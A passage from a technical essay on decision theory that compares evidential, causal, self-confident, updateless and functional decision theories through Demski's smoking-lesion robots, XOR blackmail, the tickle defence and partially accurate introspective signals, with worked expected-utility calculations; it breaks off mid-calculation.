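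A designer could add the rule to Demski's robots without giving the epistemic module any new information. The decision module would find the type whose payoffs match the utility function it is using, then calculate with the probabilities conditional on that type. Isaacs and Levinstein give a similar example of a robot servant called Hal, whose builder lacks the materials to make him certain of his own credences and utilities. The builder can still choose how Hal turns those credences and utilities into acts. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that a self-confident rule would give Hal the benefits of self-knowledge even though he cannot have that knowledge.

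### Would an uncertain agent want to follow it?

One argument for the rule uses a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose that exactly one of several propositions E is true. The theorem states that

Σ P(E) · max V(a | E) ≥ max V(a)

The left-hand side is the expected value of choosing the best act given whichever proposition is true, and the right-hand side is the value of the best act without that information. People usually take the theorem to show that free information never has negative expected value. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the agent doesn't need to learn anything for the theorem to apply. The theorem is about which probabilities the agent should want its decision to rest on.

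In Treutlein's version, for example, a CDT smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover. It expects the self-confident rule to make it smoke and gain 10 if it is one, and abstain and gain 0 if it isn't. On average, it expects to gain 5 from the rule, compared with 0 from abstaining. So even a robot that doesn't know its type has reason to want the rule.

However, the theorem assumes that acts and states are independent, and EDT is of interest mostly when they aren't. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that an EDT agent will sometimes pay to avoid information. They reply that probabilities conditional on a truth are, in expectation, at least as accurate as the agent's present ones, so they can't be worse for making decisions. They count it against EDT or CDT if either theory implies otherwise. This reply is plausible, but they don't prove it, and a committed EDT agent could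 reject it.

The theorem also evaluates every outcome with a single utility function, while the robots are unsure which one they have. In Demski's version, a smoke-lover expects the rule to make it abstain if it turns out to be a non-smoke-lover. By its own utilities, the rule is then worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45, while smoking regardless of type is worth −40, so it would rather just smoke. It loses nothing by following the rule, since it is a smoke-lover and the rule makes it smoke. But an agent unsure of its utilities won't always prefer the rule in advance. The better argument for the rule in the robots' case is that it picks the better act for every robot, judged by that robot's own utilities.

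Isaacs and Levinstein also show that someone can exploit an agent who ignores her decision situation. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks each equally likely. At every world she can buy two bets for 25 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. When her credence is 0.6, she gives the first bet a 30% chance of winning and the second a 20% chance, so she buys only the first, which can't win because her credence isn't 0.4. When her credence is 0.4, she buys only the second, which can't win either, so she loses 25 cents either way.

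This exploitation is unusual because no set of bets that Jane buys in any one world would lose in every world. She is still certain to lose, because her credences determine which bets she buys and also make those bets fail. One could reply that Jane is already irrational, because she doesn't trust her own judgement. When her credence is 0.4, she thinks rain would be only 40% likely even if her credence were 0.6. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that someone who can't tell what her opinions are may have no more reason to trust them than a stranger's.

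### Can an agent follow a rule it cannot check?

Decision theory is supposed to tell agents what to do, but a self-confident theory gives advice that depends on facts they may not know. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. Someone who can't tell which act would have the best results can't use that fact to decide. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their theory can look bizarre to the agent following it. To win a nickel, a self-confident agent would bet her life that she is in the decision situation she is actually in. She would always win, but she might well expect to die and be unable to explain why she had accepted the bet.

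Their main reply is that standard theories also depend on facts the agent may not know. Suppose a woman is confident of rain but has little idea how confident she is. Under both EDT and CDT, she should accept an even bet on rain, but she can't work this out because the answer depends on a credence she can't identify. Demski's robots have the same difficulty. A standard CDT smoke-lover smokes because of a utility function it doesn't know it has, and it couldn't explain its choice any more than a self-confident smoke-lover could.

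Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar point about available acts. John sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to pick it up, but his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital without the money. He thought getting the $100 was one of his options, but it wasn't. A theory that recommends the best available act therefore depends on something John didn't know. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, instead holds that an agent's options should not contain any information the agent is unsure of, though he thinks no existing account meets this requirement while still distinguishing all the available acts. If someone found such an account, John's case would give less support to self-confident theories.

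The rule can even be easier to follow than a standard theory. Isaacs and Levinstein return to Paul and the psychopath button, but now suppose that Paul is unsure of his own utilities, which are still 10 for a world without psychopaths and −100 for his own death. Suppose he gives himself a 10% chance of having a utility function that favours the killing, and that half of the people with such a function are psychopaths and nobody else is. His overall chance of being a psychopath is then 5%, and standard CDT values pressing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Under standard CDT he should therefore press, but he can't work this out because he doesn't know his utilities.

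Self-confident CDT uses the 50% chance of being a psychopath that goes with Paul's actual utilities, which makes pressing worth −45. Paul doesn't need to know what those utilities are to work out that he shouldn't press, because if they favour killing the psychopaths, he is too likely to be one himself, and otherwise he has no reason to press.

The corresponding example for EDT is about a smoker, Susan. She knows that she would rather smoke than not, but doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She believes that one of these preferences is linked to a condition that causes cancer, but she isn't sure which one she believes it is. Someone offers her a Camel. Accepting would be evidence that she prefers Camels, and so perhaps evidence of the condition. But a self-confident calculation assumes her actual preference, whichever it is, so accepting is no further evidence of the condition.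 She can conclude that she should smoke.

Demski's robots can't reason this way. A robot that considered both possibilities would conclude that it should smoke if it is a smoke-lover and abstain if it isn't, so it still wouldn't know what to do. Its decision module can apply the rule, but its epistemic module can't predict what the rule will recommend. The robots are therefore a harder test for Isaacs and Levinstein than Paul or Susan is.

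Standard and self-confident theories also use the unknown facts differently. Under both, a smoke-lover's utility function determines how much it wants each outcome, but under self-confident theories it also serves as evidence about whether the hunter is coming. The first use is familiar, because desires can influence people who don't realize they have them. Evidence, however, normally has to be something the agent has learned. So someone who thinks rational choice must rest on the agent's own evidence can accept the standard theories' dependence on unknown utilities and still reject the self-confident rule.

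Such a critic might also ask why the rule stops at the decision situation. An agent could equally act as if it were certain of its actual height, or of every truth. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that a decision theory already takes credences, utilities and available acts as inputs, while height would be an addition. They don't object to adding it, and think it might be a good idea if a builder could make an agent's acts depend on its height. This makes the rule look more like advice to a designer than to the agent.

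### What the rule leaves unsettled

Many theorists define an agent's credences by its preferences, including the bets it would accept. On this definition, a self-confident agent cannot be unsure of its type. A self-confident smoke-lover would bet at any odds that it is a smoke-lover, so it counts as certain of its type, even though its epistemic module assigns this a probability of 50%.

Isaacs and Levinstein prefer to treat credences and utilities as real features of an agent that don't depend on its preferences. They think this at least models some artificial agents well, since reinforcement-learning systems can store rewards and probabilities as explicit numbers. For those who define credences by preferences, they adapt a theorem of Joyce's that starts from two rankings of propositions, one by how likely the agent thinks they are and one by how much it would like them to be true. In their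 version, the likelihood ranking can leave the agent's decision situation open, while the preference ranking excludes every possibility in which that situation is different. Demski's division of a robot into two modules fits this version well.

The rule also doesn't make EDT and CDT agree in general. They agree about the robots because the robots' acts are evidence of danger only through their utility functions. Even if the hunter were less accurate, destroying 55% of smoke-lovers and 45% of the others, a self-confident smoke-lover would assign a 55% chance of destruction to either act and still smoke. But the rule doesn't ensure agreement when an act is evidence of something outside the decision situation. In Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example, if the damage doesn't affect the agent's credences, utilities or options, taking the best act is still evidence of damage, so self-confident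 EDT may reject the act while self-confident CDT takes it.

Isaacs and Levinstein accept that such disagreements remain. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, they try to improve both theories and don't choose between them. But in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), they argue that EDT is flawed and that Lewis was right to accuse it of managing the news. They think Newcomb's problem was the wrong example for him to choose, since some of EDT's rivals give the same advice in that case.

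## Does choosing a policy in advance solve the problem?

In the calculations so far, a robot decides when it has the chance to smoke. It could instead choose a policy beforehand. A policy prescribes an act for each thing the agent might observe, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, and otherwise leave it at home". An updateless agent picks its policy before it updates its beliefs on any of those observations, and does not reconsider afterwards. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls an agent updateless if it is asked to choose a policy as soon as it comes into existence. Updateless EDT uses EDT to make this choice, and updateless CDT uses CDT.

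Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason for choosing a policy in advance. An agent that chooses policies can do everything an ordinary agent can, because it can adopt the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation. The reverse isn't true, since an ordinary agent sometimes wishes it had committed itself earlier. A CDT agent that foresees such a situation will even pay for the chance to commit. An updateless agent doesn't need to pay, because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act.

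### How it helps against blackmail

Choosing a policy in advance leads EDT to the right choice in XOR blackmail, where a researcher demands $100 million from an AI if either there is a $150 million scandal or the AI will pay, but not both. Soares and Fallenstein put the chance of a scandal at 0.4%. An EDT agent pays if it decides after receiving the demand, but refuses if it chooses its policy beforehand.

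Suppose the agent chooses a policy before it hears from the researcher. If its policy is to pay, it gets the demand whenever there is no scandal, and when there is one it loses $150 million without getting any demand. If its policy is to refuse, it gets the demand only when there is a scandal. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are

Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Refuse: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

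An EDT agent that chooses its policy in advance will refuse to pay. The chance of a scandal is 0.4% under either policy, so the choice of policy is not evidence about whether there is one. Paying becomes evidence that there is no scandal only after the demand arrives, because the researcher contacts payers only when there is no scandal and refusers only when there is one.

Demski found it plausible that every case that seemed to call for causal reasoning would turn out like this one. If so, the goal would be to build something like updateless EDT, although the common view around him in 2017 was that updateless CDT was better. But he offers the robots as a case that updateless EDT gets wrong.

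### A robot that chooses at birth

Demski claims that choosing early changes nothing for the robots, because there is no earlier point at which they knew less, or at least none that would help. A robot observes nothing about its type before it acts, so it has no observation to set aside, and its decision module contains its utility function from the start. A smoke-lover that chooses a policy at birth therefore makes the same calculation as before, conditioning on the policy instead of the act, and the equilibrium stays the same. With equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers adopt the policy of smoking one and a half times as often as non-smoke-lovers, which adopt it only when exploring.

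This assumes that the robots explore when they choose a policy. If they explored only when carrying it out, a non-smoke-lover would never adopt the policy of smoking. Adopting it would then prove that a robot was a smoke-lover, so no smoke-lover would adopt it either.

CDT robots also make the same choices as before. Smoke-lovers adopt a policy of smoking in Demski's version and of abstaining in Treutlein's, where smoking is better than abstaining only for a robot that the hunter will destroy.

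In XOR blackmail, an observation creates the correlation between the act and the bad news, so choosing a policy before the observation removes it. But a robot's type directly influences its choice of policy, just as it influences its choice of act, so the correlation remains when the robot chooses a policy in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein describe another case in which choosing a policy at birth is too late, this time for CDT. A researcher can release a virus that will cost him and an AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay, and he bases his prediction on the AI's original source code. Updateless CDT pays, because no choice the AI makes once it exists can affect its original code. Someone would have needed to choose the AI's policy before the code was written. The robots are in a similar position, since a robot's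 utility function and its place on the hunter's list both predate its first choice.

### Choosing before the type is known

A designer could make such an earlier choice by deciding how the robots will behave without knowing which utility function any particular robot will get. Her decision can't depend on a robot's type, so it is no evidence of that type, and she would choose the same policy under EDT and CDT. The outcomes she can achieve depend on the policies available to her.

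If she can only choose a type-blind policy, which prescribes the same act to every robot, she makes the same calculation as a robot that averages over both types' utilities. With equal numbers of each type, every robot smokes in Demski's version and abstains in Treutlein's.

A type-contingent policy can prescribe a different act to each type. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, the four possible policies have these average utilities:

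| Policy | Demski's version | Treutlein's version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody smokes | −100n | 0 |
| Everybody smokes | −90n − (1 − n) | 10n − 100(1 − n) |
| Only smoke-lovers smoke | −90n | 10n |
| Only non-smoke-lovers smoke | −100n − (1 − n) | −100(1 − n) |

The third policy is the best in both versions for any population that contains both types. In Demski's version, it beats the best type-blind policy by the smaller of 10n and 1 − n, which is only half a unit per robot when the types are equally common. In Treutlein's version, the advantage is the smaller of 10n and 100(1 − n), which is 5 units per robot when the types are equally common.

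Comparing averages like these normally requires a common scale for the two types' utilities. The third policy comes first even without one, because it gives each type the best result that type can get. Rescaling one type's utilities would change the size of the policy's advantage but not its rank.

The next table compares the standpoints for equal numbers of each type and very rare exploration. The figures are average utilities per robot.

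| Who chooses | Demski's version | Treutlein's version |
|---|---|---|
| The robot at birth, by EDT | −50 | 5 or 0 |
| The robot at birth, by CDT | −45 | 0 |
| A designer, type-blind policy | −45.5 | 0 |
| A designer, type-contingent policy | −45 | 5 |

EDT has two results in Treutlein's version because there are two stable equilibria.

A robot can carry out the type-contingent policy without learning its type. The designer only has to build the decision module so that robots with a smoke-lover's utility function smoke and the others abstain. The robots then behave as they would under the self-confident rule.

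So a more ignorant position would help, contrary to Demski's remark, but no robot has ever occupied it. In XOR blackmail, the agent wants to lose as little money as possible both before and after the demand arrives, so it can regard the earlier choice as its own. Here, the designer has to take account of two utility functions, while each robot acts on only one.

A robot might even object to her policy. Consider a non-smoke-lover that evaluates it at birth, using its own utilities and a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover:

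V(smoke only if a smoke-lover) = 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5

V(abstain in any case) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

It prefers to abstain in any case, although the designer's policy would never actually make it smoke.

### A program that looks up the robot's utilities

This preference resolves a disagreement in the comments under Demski's post. One reader argues that Demski's claim about updateless reasoning depends on what sort of policy a robot can choose. The reader agrees that nothing changes if the policy has to be a self-sufficient program. But a robot might be able to adopt a program that consults the part of the robot computing its utilities. The reader thinks there is then an equilibrium in which both types of robot switch to a CDT program of this kind, and the smoke-lovers then smoke while the others abstain.

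The reader admits that there are also bad equilibria, such as one where non-smoke-lovers stay with EDT and smoke-lovers switch only some of the time. The reader attributes these to a peculiarity of the example, in which smoke-lovers can gain from leaving EDT while non-smoke-lovers would neither gain nor lose anything.

Demski replies that non-smoke-lovers do expect to lose. A non-smoke-lover doesn't know its utility function, so it fears that the program will find a smoke-lover's utilities and smoke. The expected loss calculated above is only half a unit, but it is enough to stop non-smoke-lovers from switching even if everybody else does.

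If they don't switch, switching becomes evidence of being a smoke-lover. With equal numbers of each type, a smoke-lover values its options at roughly

V(switch) = −90 × P(smoke-lover | switch)

V(stay with EDT) = −100 × 0.5 = −50

The two are equal when the probability is 5/9. Smoke-lovers therefore switch 1.25 times as often as robots that switch at random, and nearly all of them stay with EDT. This is the bad equilibrium the reader described, and it is the only one for robots that calculate as Demski's do.

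Demski also considers a non-smoke-lover that did want to switch. He says it would write a non-smoke-lover's utilities directly into the new program, but he expects the evidence this gives about its type to cancel any reason for switching. That evidence would actually be good news for a non-smoke-lover, since the hunter spares that type. Smoke-lovers are the ones with a problem. A smoke-lover that writes its own utilities into a CDT program has in effect adopted the policy of smoking, which is bad news, and one that writes in a non-smoke-lover's utilities has adopted the policy of abstaining. Demski wondered about programs that switch between written utilities and consulted ones, but suspected that any useful choice of this sort would also reveal too much.

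The reader conceded the point and added that things get odd if the robots don't commit once and for all, because a robot doesn't trust its future self. This distrust has the same source as the non-smoke-lover's fear. The robot calculates with one utility function and believes its future self may act on another, although the two functions are in fact the same.

Demski is right about the robots he defined, which multiply their own utilities by the probability of being either type. The reader's premise holds for robots that treat their actual type as given. Such a non-smoke-lover expects a utility of 0 whether it switches or not, and such a smoke-lover expects −90 if it switches and −100 if it keeps a policy of abstaining. Both types can then switch in equilibrium. But these robots don't need the program, because they would make the right choice without it.

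The program is more useful to robots that average over both types' utilities. When the types are equally common, all of these robots value the program at −45, compared with −45.5 for everybody smoking and −50 for nobody smoking, so they would all adopt it. It would also let them act differently from one another, which averaging alone does not.

Neither participant discusses the program for Treutlein's version, where it does much better. An ordinary CDT program would still refuse to smoke there, but a robot could adopt a program that smokes if and only if it finds a smoke-lover's utilities. A smoke-lover values this at

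V(adopt) = 10 × P(smoke-lover | adopt)

because the program smokes only when smoking is worth 10, and otherwise gets 0. The value is positive however small the probability is, so smoke-lovers prefer the program to abstaining under both EDT and CDT. Non-smoke-lovers value it at −100 times the same probability and decline it, which costs them nothing. The smoke-lovers then smoke, and the equilibrium in which EDT smoke-lovers all abstain disappears.

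The two versions differ because a smoke-lover wants different things in case it is the other type. In Treutlein's version, it wants to smoke only if it is a smoke-lover, and the program does that. In Demski's version, it wants to smoke either way, and only the bad news deters it, which the program doesn't remove.

### Choosing the rule instead of the act

Some theories combine choosing a policy with a different account of what a choice affects. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in several places, such as by an exact copy of the agent or by a predictor that simulates it. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results if every instance of the function gave it. In the Smoking Lesion problem, FDT recommends smoking, because no output of the function affects who has the lesion.

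Wei Dai made a similar proposal earlier, in 2009, called updateless decision theory (UDT). Soares and Fallenstein trace it to two ideas: choosing a policy, and working out what would follow if the agent's algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. They say nobody has yet formalized the second idea satisfactorily.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents these theories with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An ordinary causal graph has one node for each variable, such as the agent's decision, a prediction and the resulting utility. A mechanised graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's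 mechanism, because the predictor relies on what it knows about the rule.

An agent can now condition or intervene on either the decision D or the rule R:

EDT: E(U | D, observations)

CDT: E(U | do(D), observations)

Updateless EDT: E(U | R)

Updateless CDT: E(U | do(R))

FDT uses the last formula too, but in a graph whose arrows can also represent logical dependence. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs the same code, updateless CDT defects because physically changing the agent's own rule would not change the twin's. FDT's graph makes the twin's rule depend logically on the agent's, so FDT cooperates.

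The updateless formulas evaluate a rule instead of a single decision, and they don't condition on the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes to explain why both changes are necessary. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts a million dollars in one box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave the thousand in the other. EDT and CDT agents take everything they see and average $11,000. An agent committed to leaving the thousand whenever it sees the million averages $990,010. An agent that chose a rule but still conditioned on seeing the million would have no reason to make that commitment.

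MacDermott and colleagues leave the mechanism of the utility variable out of their diagrams because their examples don't need it. The robot example does, because there the mechanism is the robot's type. Arrows lead from the type to both the decision rule and the hunter's list. Conditioning on the rule keeps both arrows, so the rule is evidence of danger and updateless EDT leads nearly all smoke-lovers to abstain. Intervening on the rule removes the arrow from the type to the rule, so a smoke-lover's probability of destruction stays at 50% whichever rule it considers.

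The same graph suggests how robots could learn the two probabilities. According to MacDermott and colleagues, updateless CDT needs data from an experiment that assigns decision rules to agents at random. With equal numbers of each type, the hunter would destroy half the robots that an experimenter had assigned to smoke. If she merely watched a population of EDT robots, she would see the hunter destroy 60% of smokers.

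In this graph, FDT agrees with updateless CDT because the hunter's list doesn't depend, even logically, on what the robots' decision function recommends. In Demski's version, smoke-lovers who follow FDT choose to smoke. In Treutlein's version, they abstain if they can choose only between a rule of smoking and a rule of abstaining, but they smoke if a rule can take the utility function as an input.

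The graph of the designer's type-contingent policy has an arrow from the type to the act but none from the type to the rule. Every robot has the same rule, "smoke if you are a smoke-lover", so the rule gives no evidence of a robot's type. If a robot chooses the rule using its own utilities, the graph again has an arrow from the type to the rule, and updateless EDT goes wrong again.

UDT is harder to classify. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai meant it to be evidential, but it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the Smoking Lesion, which would mean that it recommends smoking. They prefer to group it with FDT because both theories seem intended to use the same notion of what depends on a choice, but they warn that the two are hard to compare while neither has a formal definition.

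They also suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only observed frequencies, whereas FDT needs to know what would follow from changing an algorithm's output, and nobody can yet say how an agent would find that out. The two theories also seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are ill-defined, such as the Smoking Lesion. The robots' problem weakens this second argument, because it is well defined and the theories still disagree about it. The substitution looks safer for agents that know their own utility functions, since they learn nothing new about their type from choosing a rule.

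## Does some introspection remove the problem?

Choosing a policy at birth doesn't help an EDT smoke-lover, because its policy is as much evidence of its type as its act would be. Telling the robot its type would help, because its later actions could then give it no new evidence about the hunter. Defenders of EDT have long argued that ordinary decision makers are already in roughly this position, because they can feel what they want.

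### The tickle defence

When two events have a common cause, each can be evidence of the other. Someone who already knows enough about the cause can ignore that evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the idea, a cause C screens off a sign S from an effect E if

P(E | C and S) = P(E | C)

Suppose that half of all people have a gene that always leads to cancer. Of those with the gene, 90% crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of everyone else. Nearly everybody with a craving smokes, and almost nobody else does. As in the textbook example, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. So about 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the gene. An EDT agent who knew only this would value smoking at about −8 and abstaining at about −1, so she would abstain.

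Now suppose that she notices she has a craving. The gene affects smoking only through the craving, so 90% of people with a craving have the gene, whether they smoke or not. Her calculation becomes

V(smoke) = 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8

V(abstain) = 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9

The craving (the "tickle") is evidence that she has the gene, but smoking adds no further evidence, so she smokes, as CDT recommends. She still doesn't know whether she has the gene, but the defence only requires her to notice the craving, since that is the only way the gene could influence her choice.

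Many choices don't involve a distinctive feeling of this kind, so Ellery Eells gave a more general version in 1981 and 1982. He assumed that an agent chooses on the basis of her beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. If a common cause can influence her choice only through these, her act gives her no further evidence of that cause. Eells also applied this to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs and desires lead both to her choice and to the prediction. Once she knows them, the probability that the million is in the box is the same for either choice, so EDT tells her to take both boxes.

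People who like EDT because it leads to the million won't welcome that result. Paul Horwich, who favours taking one box, objected that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. She might doubt, for example, that she maximizes expected utility. She could then still learn something from her choice about how she decides, and so about the prediction. Eells answered in 1984 with a version in which the agent keeps learning about herself as she deliberates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued that even this version doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every problem, and that when EDT gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reasons.

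Horwich's objection doesn't affect Demski's robots. The hunter destroys robots because of the utility function they have, regardless of how they use it. A robot that knew its utility function would know whether the hunter was coming, even if it knew nothing about its own decision rule.

The robots do, however, illustrate David Lewis's reply to Eells. Lewis argued in 1981 that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that a decision theory should cover what it is rational for them to do, too. The robots lack self-knowledge because *Smoking Lesion Steelman* stipulates that they have no access to their source code, not because they reason badly, and better reasoning can't supply a missing connection between two of a robot's parts. This weakens the answer an evidentialist could give to Lewis, that such agents fall short of ideal rationality and so an ideal theory needn't cover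 them. Lewis was defending CDT, but if Treutlein is right about his own version of the story, CDT also fails Lewis's standard, because its recommendations are bad for agents who lack self-knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to deliberate that doesn't depend on self-knowledge. An agent should keep her basic desires constant as she imagines each act, so someone who prefers vanilla shouldn't imagine that she would prefer chocolate if she chose it. A robot could do this without knowing its desires, but it would then ignore the connection between its act and its type, which EDT requires it to consider.

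### Does conditioning on the common cause amount to causal reasoning?

In statistics, a confounder is a factor that influences both an act and an outcome. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, interprets the tickle defence as a way of conditioning on one. The craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so knowing about the craving removes the misleading correlation just as knowing about the gene would. Vassend argues that even an EDT agent that conditions on every confounder won't always reproduce causal reasoning.

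In Vassend's example, you have a computer that works most of the time but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you have no technical expertise. You should clearly leave the computer alone, for two natural reasons. Leaving it alone won't affect how well it works, and tinkering will probably make it worse.

Vassend proves that an EDT agent can't accept both reasons if it expresses them as conditional probabilities. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of working if you leave it alone and a 50% chance if you tinker, and there is a 20% chance that you will tinker. Its overall chance of working is

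0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

So leaving the computer alone raises its chance of working from 82% to 90%, which contradicts the claim that leaving it alone makes no difference. The same is true of going to the cinema instead of tinkering. The 82% is an average over your possible acts, so if one act lowers the chance, another must raise it. There is no confounder in this example, so conditioning on one can't help.

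In Vassend's causal model, the machine works only when two of its parts are in the same state, and one part normally follows the other. If it follows correctly 90% of the time, the machine works 90% of the time. Tinkering does harm because it forces that part into a fixed state, which breaks the link. If the other part is equally likely to be in either state, the two then match only half the time. CDT represents tinkering as a change to the undisturbed machine. Doing nothing therefore leaves the machine's 90% chance of working unchanged, so a CDT agent can accept both reasons.

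An EDT agent in this example still compares 90% with 50% and leaves the computer alone, so the example doesn't show that EDT gives bad advice. The contradiction also requires some chance that you will tinker, since someone certain to leave the computer alone could accept both reasons. And 82% is a sensible estimate of how likely the computer is to work, given that you might tinker with it.

Vassend thinks a decision theory should also explain why an act is best, and that EDT misses a natural reason if it has to treat a trip to the cinema as making the computer more likely to work. An evidentialist could keep one set of probabilities for the undisturbed machine and another for the machine with someone acting on it. Vassend replies that the difference between the two sets is causal, so EDT gives no reason to keep both. As in the dispute over reference classes, the worry is that causal reasoning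 determines the answer before EDT is applied, since an evidentialist could simply set P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)).

The robots' type is a confounder, and conditioning on it does give the act that CDT recommends. Vassend's argument therefore doesn't count against removing the robots' problem through self-knowledge, although it supports Sobel's view that EDT and CDT would still recommend the same act for different reasons.

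### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Real introspection is usually partial. Suppose that each robot's epistemic module receives a private signal, "smoke-lover" or "non-smoke-lover", which is correct with probability r for both types. As in Demski's version, there are equal numbers of each type, and the payoffs are the same.

An EDT robot conditions on everything it knows, so it compares itself only with robots that received the same signal. Among those with the "smoke-lover" signal, a fraction r are smoke-lovers. Among the rest, the fraction is 1 − r. Each group is like a separate population with its own share of smoke-lovers, so the formulas for populations apply to each. When exploration is very rare, they give these results:

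| Accuracy of the signal (r) | Smoke-lovers with the right signal smoke | Smoke-lovers with the wrong signal smoke | Share of all smoke-lovers who smoke | Average loss per smoke-lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 × ε | 1.5 × ε | almost none | 10 |
| 80% | 2.25 × ε | 1.7 × ε | almost none | 10 |
| 95% | 53% | 3.4 × ε | 50% | 5 |
| 99% | 91% | 12 × ε | 90% | 1 |

A signal that is right 80% of the time therefore barely helps the robots. A smoke-lover that receives it already thinks it has an 80% chance of being destroyed, but smoking could still raise that to 90% or more, enough to deter it. When the signal's accuracy r is above 90%, the share of smoke-lovers who smoke is 10r − 9, and the average loss per smoke-lover is 100(1 − r) units. Most of the benefit of introspection comes from the last few percentage points of accuracy.

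The craving in the earlier example was also only 90% reliable as a sign of the gene, yet it completely removed the conflict between EDT and CDT because the gene could influence smoking only through the craving. A robot's utility function, however, feeds directly into its decision module, whatever the signal. A smoke-lover with the wrong signal still calculates with a smoke-lover's utilities, so among robots with the same signal, smoking is still evidence of being a smoke-lover. An EDT agent therefore benefits much less from an imperfect reading of its desires than from direct knowledge of the desires that will determine its choice.

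False alarms matter in a similar way. Suppose every smoke-lover feels a craving, but so do 5% of non-smoke-lovers. A robot with a craving then has about a 95% chance of being a smoke-lover, and 55% of smoke-lovers smoke. If more than one in nine non-smoke-lovers felt the craving, almost no smoke-lovers would smoke by choice. Robots can also combine independent signals. If each robot receives two signals that are each 80% accurate, 64% of smoke-lovers get two correct ones and become about 94% sure of their type. About 28% of all smoke-lovers then smoke.

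The accuracy a robot needs also depends on how common its type is. A smoke-lover smokes freely only when its signal makes it more than 90% sure that it is a smoke-lover. With equal numbers of each type, the signal must be more than 90% accurate. If only one robot in ten is a smoke-lover, half of the "smoke-lover" signals from a 90% accurate source are wrong, and the required accuracy rises to 98.8%. A smaller benefit from smoking also raises the required accuracy. If smoking were worth 1 unit instead of 10, a smoke-lover would have to be 99% sure.

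CDT makes better use of an imperfect signal in Treutlein's version, where CDT goes wrong, than EDT does in Demski's. In Treutlein's version, a CDT smoke-lover with the "smoke-lover" signal values smoking at 100r − 90, so it too smokes only if the signal is more than 90% accurate. Above that accuracy, every CDT smoke-lover that receives the right signal smokes. At 95%, the average smoke-lover loses only half a unit under CDT in Treutlein's version, compared with 5 units under EDT in Demski's. Some EDT smoke-lovers still abstain because abstaining is good news, whereas a CDT robot ignores that news.

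### Learning from remembered choices

A robot without any inner signal could still learn about its utility function if it remembered its past choices. For CDT robots in Demski's version, one remembered choice is usually enough, because nearly all smokers are smoke-lovers and nearly all abstainers are not.

EDT robots learn much more slowly, because the two types behave almost alike. A smoke-lover smokes 1.5% of the time and a non-smoke-lover 1% of the time, so in 2,000 choices a typical smoke-lover smokes about 30 times and a typical non-smoke-lover about 20. A robot that has smoked 30 times has odds of about 9 to 1 of being a smoke-lover, which is the confidence at which smoke-lovers start to smoke freely. But after 2,000 choices, about one smoke-lover in six would, by chance, have smoked so rarely that its record was evidence for the wrong type. If exploration were ten times rarer, a robot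 would need about 20,000 choices.

These figures are based on fixed rates, but the rates would change as the robots learned. Suppose that robots compare themselves with others that have the same record and treat each choice separately. If a robot that starts at 50% smokes, it becomes 10 percentage points more confident that it is a smoke-lover, because that is the gap at which smoke-lovers are indifferent. Each time it abstains, it becomes about an eighth of a point less confident. A smoke-lover that has reached 80% smokes 2.25 times as often as a non-smoke-lover, so its later choices are stronger evidence of its type than its early ones were. Learning therefore speeds up, and 2,000 is an overestimate for a typical smoke-lover. Still, EDT smoke-lovers stay ignorant for so long largely because EDT discourages the behaviour that would have revealed their type.

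Demski later conjectured that advanced AI systems will face no fundamental barrier to introspection. He accepts that philosophers distinguish EDT from CDT partly because, as Lewis had argued, a decision theory should still work when introspection fails. But he points to progress in mathematical work on systems that reason about themselves, including logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements a system has not yet proved, such as statements about its own future beliefs. Even if he is right, introspection may still be inaccurate, and the robots need it to be very accurate. A trained system such as a language model may have no separate utility function to look up, so the practical test would be how accurately it can report a preference it acquired in training or predict its own choices. In a case like Demski's, 80% accuracy would leave EDT's recommendation almost unchanged.

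### Paying to find out

Suppose each robot can pay 1 unit to learn its type for certain before deciding whether to smoke. Robots of both types also pay by accident, at the exploration rate.

A smoke-lover in Demski's version expects that if it looks and finds it is a smoke-lover, it will smoke, and that if it finds it is a non-smoke-lover, it will abstain. Let x be the probability that it is a smoke-lover given that it looks. Then

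V(look) = −91x − (1 − x) = −1 − 90x

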